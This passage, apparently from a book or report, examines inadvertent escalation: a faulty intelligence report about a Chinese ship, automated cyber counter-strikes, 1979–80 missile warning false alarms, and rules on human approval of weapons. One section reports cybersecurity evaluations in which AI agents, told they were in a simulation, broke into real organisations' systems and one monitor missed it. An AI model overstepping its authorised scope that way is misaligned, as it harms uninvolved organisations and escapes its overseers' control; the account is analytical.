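One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". That is probably an exaggeration, since two earlier American mistakes caused lasting anger in China but did not lead to fighting. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, but a search in a Saudi port found no such ingredients. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because targeting databases still showed the embassy at an old address.

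Boarding a ship by force during a war would have been riskier than the 1993 search. The crew might have resisted, and a death on either side would have made it harder for both governments to back down. A serious crisis between two nuclear powers was therefore a real possibility, even if war between them was unlikely.

This would have been inadvertent escalation, with each government knowing something the other did not. American leaders would have thought they were acting on good evidence. Chinese leaders could have quickly found out that the cargo was harmless, and might have concluded that the nuclear claim was a pretext. They would have had little reason to guess that a chatbot was responsible.

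China's public reaction in September was mild. In Feng's article for the state newspaper Global Times, Chinese analysts called for cooperation with the United States on AI safety. Shen Yi of Fudan University said that AI's military advantages become risks when speed takes priority over verification. But by then it was known that the operation had stopped, and a boarding would have been much harder to discuss calmly.

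### Why one check would not have worked for both

Officials prevented the boarding by comparing the report with the intelligence behind it. The same check might well have failed at Minab, because the proposed target matched its database record, which was wrong. Reviewers who traced the target back to the database would have found it listed as a naval facility. They needed evidence from outside that record, such as a current image, a public map or the analyst's note from 2019.

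New images would have been less useful for the ship, because a photograph of its deck would not have shown what was in the hold. Boarding was one way to find out, but it was the act most likely to cause a crisis. Reading the original intelligence was easier and much safer.

The check on the ship came only after aircraft had taken off, and the published accounts do not mention a rule requiring it. It still came in time because aircraft can turn back and a boarding party can wait. By the teacher's account, anyone who realised the mistake at Minab when the first missile hit would have had less than a minute before the second.

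The ship incident became known because officials found the mistake and someone later told CNN. If troops had boarded a less politically sensitive ship and found ordinary cargo, their commanders might have blamed a bad tip and never asked how the analyst had written the report.

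## Automated responses to cyberattacks

Officials had time to find the mistake because the American aircraft flying towards the Chinese ship could turn back. An attack on a computer network can do its damage within seconds, and defenders have long let software respond without human approval. Most of these responses affect only the defender's own machines. The software becomes a danger to other countries when it acts on machines that belong to someone else.

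### From blocking traffic to striking back

| Response | Where it takes effect | What happens if the target is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block traffic from a suspicious address | Defender's network | Legitimate users lose access until someone lifts the block |
| Disconnect an infected computer | Defender's network | Staff lose a working computer for a while |
| Break into the machine sending the attack to see who controls it | Someone else's machine | The owner finds a foreign intruder |
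| Disable that machine or delete its data | Someone else's machine | The owner loses a service, perhaps for good |
| Attack the suspected attacker's other systems | Usually another country | A country that did nothing comes under attack |

The first two responses rarely worry another government, because a network's owner can refuse any traffic it likes. The other three happen without the consent of the machine's owner. If a government is behind them, they can look like hostile acts by one state against another.

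The US Army plans to automate responses of the first two kinds. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) describes a pilot in which AI agents would read data from the Army's network sensors and take defensive action through tools such as Microsoft Defender. Administrators could set how confident the system must be before each level of response. They would also have an "undo" function and a kill switch that stops pending actions within seconds. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that Army Cyber Command had mapped out a whole cyber protection team of agents by October.

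This design suits defence at home. An attacker might still trick the agents into cutting off something the Army needs, but the Army could reconnect it. However, a defender that wipes a machine in another country cannot restore it.

### A counter-strike on a hospital

Suppose hackers in East want to shut down West's electricity grid. They secretly take over a server at a hospital in South, a neutral country, and send their commands through it. West's automated defence detects the commands, correctly identifies the hospital's server as their source and blocks it. West also has a rule for disabling any outside machine used to attack the grid, so a few seconds later the defence breaks into the server and wipes its disks.

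The server also held the hospital's test results and drug records, so doctors postpone operations and ambulances drive on to the next town. South's investigators find signs of an intrusion from West but none from East, because the counter-strike erased the hackers' tools along with everything else. To South's government, this looks like an unprovoked attack on a hospital.

West's software made no technical mistake, since the commands were hostile and did come from that server. The flaw was in the rule, which assumed that the machine sending the attack belonged to the attacker. Software can often trace an attack to a machine in seconds, but investigators may need weeks to find out who controlled the machine and for which government.

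West also gained very little, because the block had already stopped the commands from that server, and East's hackers could move to another one. A counter-strike is more useful when an attack comes from too many machines to block, or when one server controls malicious software on thousands of victims' computers, so governments have good reasons to want the option. But attacks from many machines usually involve many innocent owners. If one hijacked machine in 200 belongs to a hospital or a similar service, an automatic strike on 500 machines will hit two or three such machines on average.

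Blocking the traffic would have given West time to check before doing anything else. It could have looked up the registered owner of the address, or phoned South's cyber-response team and asked the team to disconnect the server. A public register is a fairly independent source, though it may be as out of date as the American record of the school in Minab.

An enemy who knew West's rule could also exploit it by choosing a hospital in a country they wanted West to attack. If South had an automatic response of its own, the two defences could trigger each other, much as the booksellers' pricing programs did.

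### MonsterMind and Japan's law

In August 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked secrets of the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* magazine about a programme called MonsterMind. Reuters' *Cyber war program 'MonsterMind' could ignite accidental conflicts, warns Edward Snowden* (2014) describes it as still in development. The programme would detect internet traffic patterns that indicated a foreign attack and block the attack. *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014), a page on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes the *Wired* article as saying that software had done this for decades. MonsterMind's new feature was that it would also counterattack without human involvement.

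Snowden objected that attackers can disguise where an attack comes from. According to The Moscow Times (2014), he said someone in China could make an attack appear to originate in Russia, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". The software in his example gets the country wrong, but the example of South's hospital shows that correctly identifying the machine would not solve the problem.

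The US government has never confirmed that the MonsterMind programme existed, and Snowden's account does not show that anyone ever switched it on.

Japan has openly given officials the power to disable attackers' servers, but a person makes the decision. Its active cyber defence law passed on 16 May 2025 and will take full effect by 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expected the power to disable servers to be in use within a year and a half. Cybersecurity Help's *Japan passes cybersecurity law granting powers for preemptive defense* reports that the police will handle most attacks and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, the more complex and organised ones.

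An independent panel must approve such an action in advance, according to a Kyodo News report that Security Affairs quotes. For a server abroad, officials must also consult the foreign minister. In the hospital example, that consultation might lead officials to call South's government before anyone acted against the server.

The law's supporters also want officers to disable servers in real time, which may leave no time to ask the panel first. In that case, the law lets officers act and notify the panel afterwards. How well the safeguard works will depend on how often officers use this exception. Automatic blocking should make the exception less necessary, because a defender who has stopped the incoming traffic can usually wait for the panel.

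### What American policy allows

The American military gained the authority to run cyber operations as a traditional military activity in 2018, according to Otto's *Pentagon cyber chief* (2026). The White House's March 2026 strategy goes further in public, stating that responses to cyber threats will not be limited to the "cyber realm", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. The Strategist's *Washington's 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* argues that American practice has changed less than the government's openness about it.

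In August, President Trump ordered a programme that lets vetted companies break into and disrupt the computers of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, oversee the programme, and a company needs written approval before each operation. The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law.

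This is very different from MonsterMind, because an official who had to approve the strike on South's hospital could at least ask who owned the server. But the ban on actions likely to cause deaths only helps if the official knows that patients depend on the machine, and a request might list only an address and evidence of the attack. A company must stop if it finds that it has gone beyond its approval, but this strike would be within the approval because the hospital's server would be the approved target.

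The memorandum also presumes that a foreign group is not part of a government unless there is clear intelligence that it is. If the presumption is wrong, an American company could attack another country's intelligence service while following instructions exactly.

Critics doubt that the programme will be both fast and careful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) summarises a discussion in which Nick Leiserson pointed out that checking for conflicts with other government operations uses up the time companies were supposed to save. Jason Kikta called it "farcical" to think companies could identify attackers better than the National Security Agency. The memorandum also calls for standard templates and automation "wherever appropriate". Both could speed up approvals, but a well-formatted request may hide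 a weak identification, as the intelligence report about the Chinese ship did.

The countries where the computers are located may not care much about the American approval process. Roussey (2026) writes in *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations* that letting private companies hack back is unacceptable from France's perspective. The law firm Steptoe warns that foreign cyberattacks could affect participating companies and bystanders, and that the programme could hit non-American companies by mistake if officials do not review operations strictly.

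### Is it spying or preparation for an attack?

A government can also alarm another without disabling anything. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan argues that even a state that only wants to defend itself has good reason to break into its rivals' networks, because it can learn what attacks they are planning. But a state planning an attack also has to break in, often long beforehand. A defender who discovers the intruder can see which machines the intruder entered but often cannot tell why. The defender may then break into the other side's networks to find out, which looks just as threatening to the other side.

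The American memorandum's definition of a "Cyber Surveillance Operation" includes secretly collecting information for use in later disruptive operations, so someone who discovered such an intrusion and took it as preparation for disruption could be right.

American officials interpret Chinese intrusions in the same way. In April, Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, told Congress that China's presence in American infrastructure went "far beyond traditional espionage" and indicated preparation for a possible conflict. *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (Sutton, 2026) says this access could let China disrupt military logistics and delay deployments. An intruder's location is useful evidence, since a power station's controls are less useful to a spy than a defence ministry's email. But it cannot show whether China intends to attack or wants the option in case the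 United States attacks.

An automated defence would have to turn this uncertain judgment into a rule. If the rule treated every intruder in the grid's control system as an attacker, the defence would sometimes respond with sabotage to intruders who were only spying.

### AI agents that attacked real systems

Software that counterattacks must also correctly identify which machines it is allowed to attack. In 2026 several AI agents got this wrong during tests. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

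Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September that added a fourth incident. In all four, testers gave a model a hacking exercise and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet, and it broke into real systems while trying to complete the exercise.

Up to this point, the models look like the planners who relied on an old database, because both did what made sense given false information. Anthropic first took a similar view, describing the incidents in July as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned, meaning that they had not acted as their developers wanted. The models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

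The researchers replayed the most serious incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, the model stopped once it realised its surroundings were real, but in most replays it carried on. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no goals beyond the assigned task.

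The incidents are therefore imperfect examples of a system working as intended, because they combined a faulty set-up, a false briefing and bad judgment by the models. Better isolation would have prevented all four, as Anthropic says, but a military agent has to reach real networks to do its job, so it would need to detect when its instructions no longer matched what it found there.

A second AI may not catch the mistake either. One of Anthropic's monitors, which checked the models' written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the most serious incident. It accepted the claim in that reasoning that nothing was real, which had misled everyone else, so it was not an independent check. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour in tests.

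Newer models also did better, taking a severely harmful action in about 30 percent of runs of one simulated exercise, compared with about 80 percent for the worst earlier model. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to real networks, but even a 30 percent rate would be far too high for an agent permitted to strike back.

The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August. If the victim had been a foreign ministry during a crisis, the ministry might have blamed the United States for the intrusion, and nobody at Anthropic would have known enough to correct the mistake.

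### Do cyberattacks lead to war?

States have hacked each other for decades and have rarely responded with armed force. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), counted 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that they tended not to escalate. Iran did not respond with a military attack when Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges in its nuclear programme around 2010.

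A cyberattack can replace an armed attack. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off airstrikes, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. In September 2026, Sutton similarly described cyber operations as options leaders can use before turning to physical force.

Public opinion seems to support restraint too. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with comparable effects. There are exceptions to this restraint, such as Israel's bombing in May 2019 of a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers, though the two sides were already exchanging fire.

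This is good evidence that an ordinary cyberattack is unlikely to start a war. It is weaker evidence about automated counter-strikes, because people chose most of the recorded responses. They could ignore an intrusion, wait for better evidence or complain in private. An automatic system removes those choices from the first response, though leaders would still decide whether to follow it with missiles.

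Automation could also make rare outcomes more common by increasing the number of attempts. Even if none of the 272 operations had provoked an armed response, the true rate could be as high as about 1 percent. If it were only one in 1,000, a government whose software made 1,000 counter-strikes a year should expect about one armed response a year. Defenders of automation can fairly argue that most counter-strikes would be small and reversible, and that a fast response may stop an attack before it causes a crisis, but this argument is strongest for blocking, which carries little of the risk.

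Valeriano and Jensen warned that a more aggressive American policy could set off a spiral in which each side believed it was defending itself. American policy has since moved further in that direction. Sutton now describes cyber operations as a way to deny an enemy its data "as we go into a kinetic fight", meaning a physical one. Trump said that a cyberattack cut the power during the 2026 American raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, although experts told CyberScoop that the physical attacks alone could explain the blackout.

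If intrusions often come just before military strikes, a government that finds an intrusion during a crisis will have more reason to fear a strike than most governments did between 2000 and 2016. An automatic cyber counter-strike that hit a hospital during a crisis would then be much more dangerous than the historical record suggests.

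## Staged confirmation in missile warning

An automatic counter-strike goes from detection to damage in one step. During the Cold War, the United States instead used a staged procedure to decide whether to answer a Soviet nuclear attack. Officers could take small precautions on weak evidence, but more serious steps required more senior people and, in principle, better evidence. A testing error in 1979 and a faulty chip in 1980 caused American warning screens to show missiles that did not exist. Unlike most of the cases so far, these were malfunctions, but they show how the checks worked under pressure.

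### Three conferences

Two US senators investigated the alarms. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe a network of satellites and radars that served four command posts. NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado, judged whether an attack was under way. Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The other two posts were the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland. When data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a conference, which could rise through three levels:

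| Conference | Who took part | What they had to decide | What could happen at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four posts | Whether the data showed a threat to North America | SAC crews could board their aircraft and start the engines |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers too, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | What kind of threat it was | Steps to help forces survive, such as preparing airborne command posts for take-off |
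| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | Whether to retaliate | A nuclear launch, if the president ordered it |

The satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat. Officers routinely held display conferences about these detections, and when a change to a sensor might produce odd data. They held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Over the same periods, they held 78 and 69 conferences, respectively, about detections that might have threatened North America. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes how NORAD's duty commander would contact the sensor sites directly and then tell the other posts whether a launch was a threat.

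Hart and Goldwater counted only four alarms in those eighteen months that led to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

The main protection against error was checking the satellites against the radars, as Petrov did in 1983, because the two kinds of sensor are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. The satellites and the newest coastal radars also sent their data directly to all four posts, so officers at SAC could compare it with NORAD's processed version.

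Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describe a threat assessment conference as requiring confirmation from a second kind of sensor. Practice was looser, as the four alarms show:

| Date | What officers saw | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A missile launched from a submarine off Oregon | A radar had tracked an old rocket body falling out of orbit |
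| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack | Test data had reached the live displays |
| 15 March 1980 | Four submarine missiles, one possibly heading for North America | The Soviet Union had launched them to train its troops |
| 3 June 1980 | Missile counts that kept changing | A chip had failed |

Nothing seems to have malfunctioned in October or March. The October alarm reached Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he called the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. In March the missiles were real, so a second sensor would only have confirmed them. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. More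 tracking could narrow the path, but no sensor could measure the Soviet crew's intent.

GAO, Congress's auditor, made a similar distinction in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). It judged the November and June failures preventable, but expected mistaken launch reports to recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

### November 1979: a practice attack on live screens

NORAD tested new software on the computers that handled real warnings. On 9 November a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live display, and the system automatically sent it to the other command posts. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion, because the test software had moved into the live display in a way NORAD could never reproduce.

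*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded an account of the incident that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Jimmy Carter. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. A threat assessment conference rejected the warning as false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from when the test data appeared.

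Meanwhile, ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

The alarm may have come close to reaching President Carter by phone while the formal conference was still below the level that included him. Robert Gates, who had worked on the White House staff, later wrote that Odom phoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with reports of 250 missiles and then 2,200. According to Gates's second-hand account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

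Brown concluded that "the systems worked as designed". That is fair to the officers, but it gives the design too much credit, because NORAD had no separate computer for testing. It had asked for one before the alarm and been told there was no money. After the alarm, it got a separate test facility, which cost $16 million.

### June 1980: a chip that turned zeros into twos

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In early summer 1980, a 46-cent chip began changing some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers could not see what the computer was sending.

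At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Brown's memo to Carter, says that SAC's crews were starting their engines in less than two minutes. The count at SAC jumped to 200 and later to 2,020. Twelve minutes after the first false report, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, then 220 more that had supposedly landed already.

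The officers soon stopped believing the numbers because their direct links to the sensors showed no missiles, the counts followed no sensible pattern, and the reported attack differed from post to post.

The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference set off further precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming, and stayed in the air for several hours. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false report.

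Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The false twos reappeared, a program meant to catch them did not do so in time, and SAC's crews started their engines again. GAO lists this as a fifth threat assessment conference, but Hart and Goldwater do not. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, says that officers contained the alarm before it reached that level.

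The repairs were mostly simple. NORAD stopped using a blank attack warning to test its lines and gave its officers a display of outgoing messages. SAC had required its duty officer to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. It changed the rule so that, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's report with the sensors' own data.

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war. A writer for Warrior Maven, a defence website, also calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated, noting that no alarm ever led to a missile attack conference. They are probably right about these incidents. But both incidents were fairly easy tests of staged confirmation, because the errors entered the system after the sensors and checking the sensors exposed them.

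Sagan argued that officers might have been jumpier if the alarms had come during a crisis or at the same time as a Soviet missile test. Hart and Goldwater asked whether staff busy hunting for the source of stray data could have handled a real attack that followed.

### When both sensors are wrong

Suppose the satellites and the radars each give one false alarm a year, at a random time, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. The two alarms overlap if the radar alarm starts within ten minutes before or after the satellite alarm starts, a window of 20 minutes. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the false alarms should overlap about once in 26,000 years.

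Now suppose 5 percent of the alarms have a common cause, such as a bug in a computer that processes both kinds of data. Both sensors will then be wrong together about once in 20 years, or 1,300 times as often. Halving each sensor's alarms cuts accidental overlaps to a quarter, but only halves the alarms with a common cause. Adding a third sensor with the same flaw does not reduce common-cause alarms. To reduce joint false alarms to once in 1,000 years, engineers would have to cut the common share from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

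The 5 percent figure is an assumption, but shared equipment was the problem in both November and June. If the other posts had received only NORAD's processed version, they would have had much less to compare it with.

A crisis weakens the protection in another way. In the appendix to their paper, Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of the three justified high confidence. Strategic intelligence here means reports on how likely the Soviet Union was to attack. During a crisis these reports would already point to danger, so a false alarm from one sensor would be enough for high confidence. American forces spent 30 days on high alert over Cuba in 1962, and at the rates above, the chance of at least one false alarm in a period that long is about 15 percent.

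Officers should take a warning more seriously in a crisis, but intelligence about Soviet intentions cannot confirm that a particular missile exists. Suppose that the chance of a real attack has risen to one in 10,000 per day, and that the sensors would certainly detect it:

| Evidence during the crisis | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| Alarm from one sensor | 3.5% |
| Alarm from two fully independent sensors | 99.9% |
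| Alarm from two sensors that share 5% of their false alarms | 42% |

Even two sensors in agreement would be wrong more often than right if they shared that many errors.

### What a good procedure needs

Acting on a weak alarm can be sensible if the action does little harm when the alarm is false. If *p* is the chance that the attack is real, a step is worth taking when

*p* × (harm it would prevent in a real attack) > (1 − *p*) × (harm it would do in a false alarm)

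Suppose that starting the bombers' engines does one unit of harm in a false alarm and prevents 1,000 in a real attack. The step makes sense if *p* is above about 0.1 percent, so the single alarm, with *p* at 3.5 percent, would justify it. If a mistaken nuclear launch would do ten times as much harm as a prompt launch could prevent, *p* must be above 91 percent. The early steps can therefore rest on poor evidence, but only if they are easy to reverse. SAC's crews could shut down their engines, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

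Each more serious step should also require evidence that does not pass through the equipment that produced the first alarm. SAC's new rule after June 1980 did this, because a fault in NORAD's message system could not change what the sensors sent directly. A repeat message from NORAD's computer would not have been independent confirmation, because it would have passed through the same faulty chip.

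If time runs out while the evidence is still unclear, the default should be to do nothing irreversible. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can accept that rule because it can retaliate later. A Patriot crew that believes a missile is about to hit its own battery would find the rule much harder to accept.

Someone also needs the authority to stop the response, and the order to stop has to reach everything that earlier stages started. The Pacific command aircraft took off on 3 June because that order did not reach it. Hart and Goldwater wanted the commander who judged whether an attack was happening to be separate from the one who would respond. They admitted that the question had received little formal study, but the reasoning is good, because someone responsible for saving the bombers has a strong motive to believe the alarm.

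### The price of waiting

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles before the enemy's missiles land, on the strength of sensor reports. Barrett and colleagues use the term only for a launch that relies on one kind of sensor, and call it "launch under attack" when satellites and radars both have to report an attack. Their model uses these most likely values for the time American leaders would have to decide:

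| Attack on the United States | After one kind of sensor | After both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | About 20 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Submarine missiles | About 3 minutes | Effectively none |

Waiting for a second sensor to confirm an attack takes a quarter of the available time if the missiles are launched from land and all of it if they are launched from submarines. This creates pressure to drop the second sensor when a false alarm would be most dangerous. Barrett and colleagues assume that the United States and Russia would both drop it in a crisis, but acknowledge debate over whether either country has ever adopted such a policy.

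The case for launching early is that missiles in silos may not survive an attack, and an enemy that expects to destroy them may be more tempted to attack. The option to launch under attack entered American war plans in the late 1970s. Blair thought it weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was in progress. Some analysts would therefore take the land-based missiles off high alert. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), summarising the model by Barrett and colleagues, reports that lowering alert levels part of the time would make a mistaken war less likely, but that the effect on deliberate war needs more study. A few more minutes of confirmation seem worth the risk to a country's silos if it also has well-hidden submarines.

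Repeated alerts also carry risks. Routine display conferences rose from about four a day in 1979 to about twelve a day in early 1980, and nearly all ended the same way. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, feared a different effect, a "complacency" about false alerts "that disturbs me". Hawley had the same worry about Patriot crews.

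An adversary can also misread the precautions. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the American aircraft or Brezhnev had only read the newspaper reports. When journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and start a "chain reaction", a defence official would not rule it out and hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. NORAD launched no fighters that June, so it may have learned by then to make its precautions less conspicuous.

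Finally, an enemy who knows that the other side waits for a second sensor can try to disable that sensor. Because of this risk, NORAD would have treated an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack, according to Blair. The rule makes jamming less useful, but it also means a power cut could count as evidence of a nuclear strike. A third kind of sensor, or weapons that can survive an attack that lands before it is confirmed, would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

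### Adding AI to the warning system

After the repairs of 1980, GAO found that NORAD had addressed the known causes of the false alarms but that "the false events have not stopped". Some people now hope that AI can do better.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways software could help check missile warnings. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor from odd patterns in its readings. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources. Agahi wants safeguards to ensure that such systems support human judgment rather than replace it.

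Spotting faulty equipment is probably the safest of these uses, and it might have caught the twos in June 1980. Combining the data is riskier, because if one model interprets both satellite and radar data, a flaw in it can distort both readings. Combining may also hide disagreements between sources. The officers that June grew suspicious partly because their screens did not match, and a program that merged everything into one estimate could have removed that clue. A better design would run separate models on separate data and let officers see the original reports. But two models trained on the same past launches might still make the same mistake about an unfamiliar one.

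CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends using AI for narrow questions and leaving people to interpret an adversary's intentions. The alarm of March 1980 supports this division. A good model would have correctly answered the narrow question of whether missiles had taken off, but judging whether the four missiles from the Kuril Islands were part of a training exercise required knowledge of politics and Soviet habits as well as sensor data.

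In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) would extend nuclear safeguards to other automated forces. Soldiers can question a strange order or refuse an illegal one, but machines that replace them may pass a bad order down the chain of command unchecked. Torges proposes codes that prove orders are genuine, limits on how much of a force any one commander or computer can control, and a requirement that more than one party agree to commit the force.

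Coded proof would not have helped in June 1980, because the false warnings did come from NORAD. Requiring a second party is closer to staged confirmation, but it works only if that party has its own information. Torges also points out that commanders have good reason to adopt safeguards that protect their control, but often resist those that constrain them. Checks that commanders can waive are therefore fragile. Before the strike on the school in Minab, senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that their target data were old.

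### Could rivals agree to pause?

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into "operational safeguards". This is useful because a promise that a person will decide does not specify what evidence that person will see. Two rivals could, for example, promise to require confirmation from two kinds of sensor before any launch, but neither could easily check that the other had complied.

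The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty that would build a pause into all military AI. The systems would measure escalation by factors such as the number of fighters, fronts and types of weapon involved. If the measure rose too fast, they would suspend or scale back attacks but continue surveillance. The proposal is modelled on trading halts, although two armies have no equivalent of an exchange to impose one. Its supporters accept that a pause might favour an aggressor who stayed below the threshold, and that defenders could suffer short-term defeats.

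The two sides would also measure differently. If West's system counts 50 attacking drones and East's counts 30, West may stop while East carries on. West would then take the losses, even though both sides were following the treaty.

A conditional pause looks more workable. Each side would hold its fire only as long as its own sensors detected no new launch. A side that cheated would gain only the time between firing and detection, so neither side would need to trust the other's software. This could work for missiles, which are hot and easy to detect, but it would work poorly for cyberattacks, because a victim may not notice an intrusion for months. It also would not stop an enemy from using the pause to reload or move its launchers.

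Agreements about communication are easier. In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a protocol on urgent messages about nuclear incidents. The protocol may have stayed entirely secret until 2013. A modern version could give automated forces a standard way to report an accidental launch. An attacker could send the same message as a trick, so the receiving side should treat it only as a reason to recheck its sensors before doing anything irreversible.

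The message would also have to arrive quickly. The United States took 20 days to answer Brezhnev's complaint about the November alarm, partly because officials disagreed about how harsh the reply should be.

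## Human approval: the rules, and how well people catch errors

Rival governments cannot easily check each other's software, so they tend to promise something simpler, that a person will make the final decision. The main American rule of this kind for conventional weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, first issued it in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense's January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive permits these weapons as well as semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

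### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Under the directive, designers must build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each shot, because a commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding to switch on a weapon in a particular place against a particular kind of target. West's commanders in the border example could argue that they did this when they chose the battery's firing rule.

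The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the original. In his annotated copy of the directive (CNAS, 2023), Scharre notes that the phrase has been central to the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, so changing it would have been a major step.

Some vagueness in the rules is defensible, because one fixed standard would be either too strict for urgent decisions or too lax for slower ones. A ship's crew facing twenty missiles has no time to approve each interceptor, while planners with a list of buildings may have weeks. But the vague wording also lets the officials who want a weapon decide how much human judgment its use requires, and outsiders can hardly ever show that they chose wrongly.

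The rule on time and area is more concrete, requiring a weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. For example, a drone sent to hunt tanks in one valley for half an hour must not move into the next valley or continue past the half hour without that input. These limits reduce the number of unexpected situations a weapon can encounter, but they don't prevent mistakes within the permitted time and area. The Iranian airliner shot down by mistake in 1988 and the British Tornado shot down by mistake in 2003 were both inside the area that the crews were defending.

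The directive also requires controls that make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. That rule might have saved Lieutenant White, the Navy pilot killed in 2003, because the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to get ready did not expect them to fire.

### Testing and senior review

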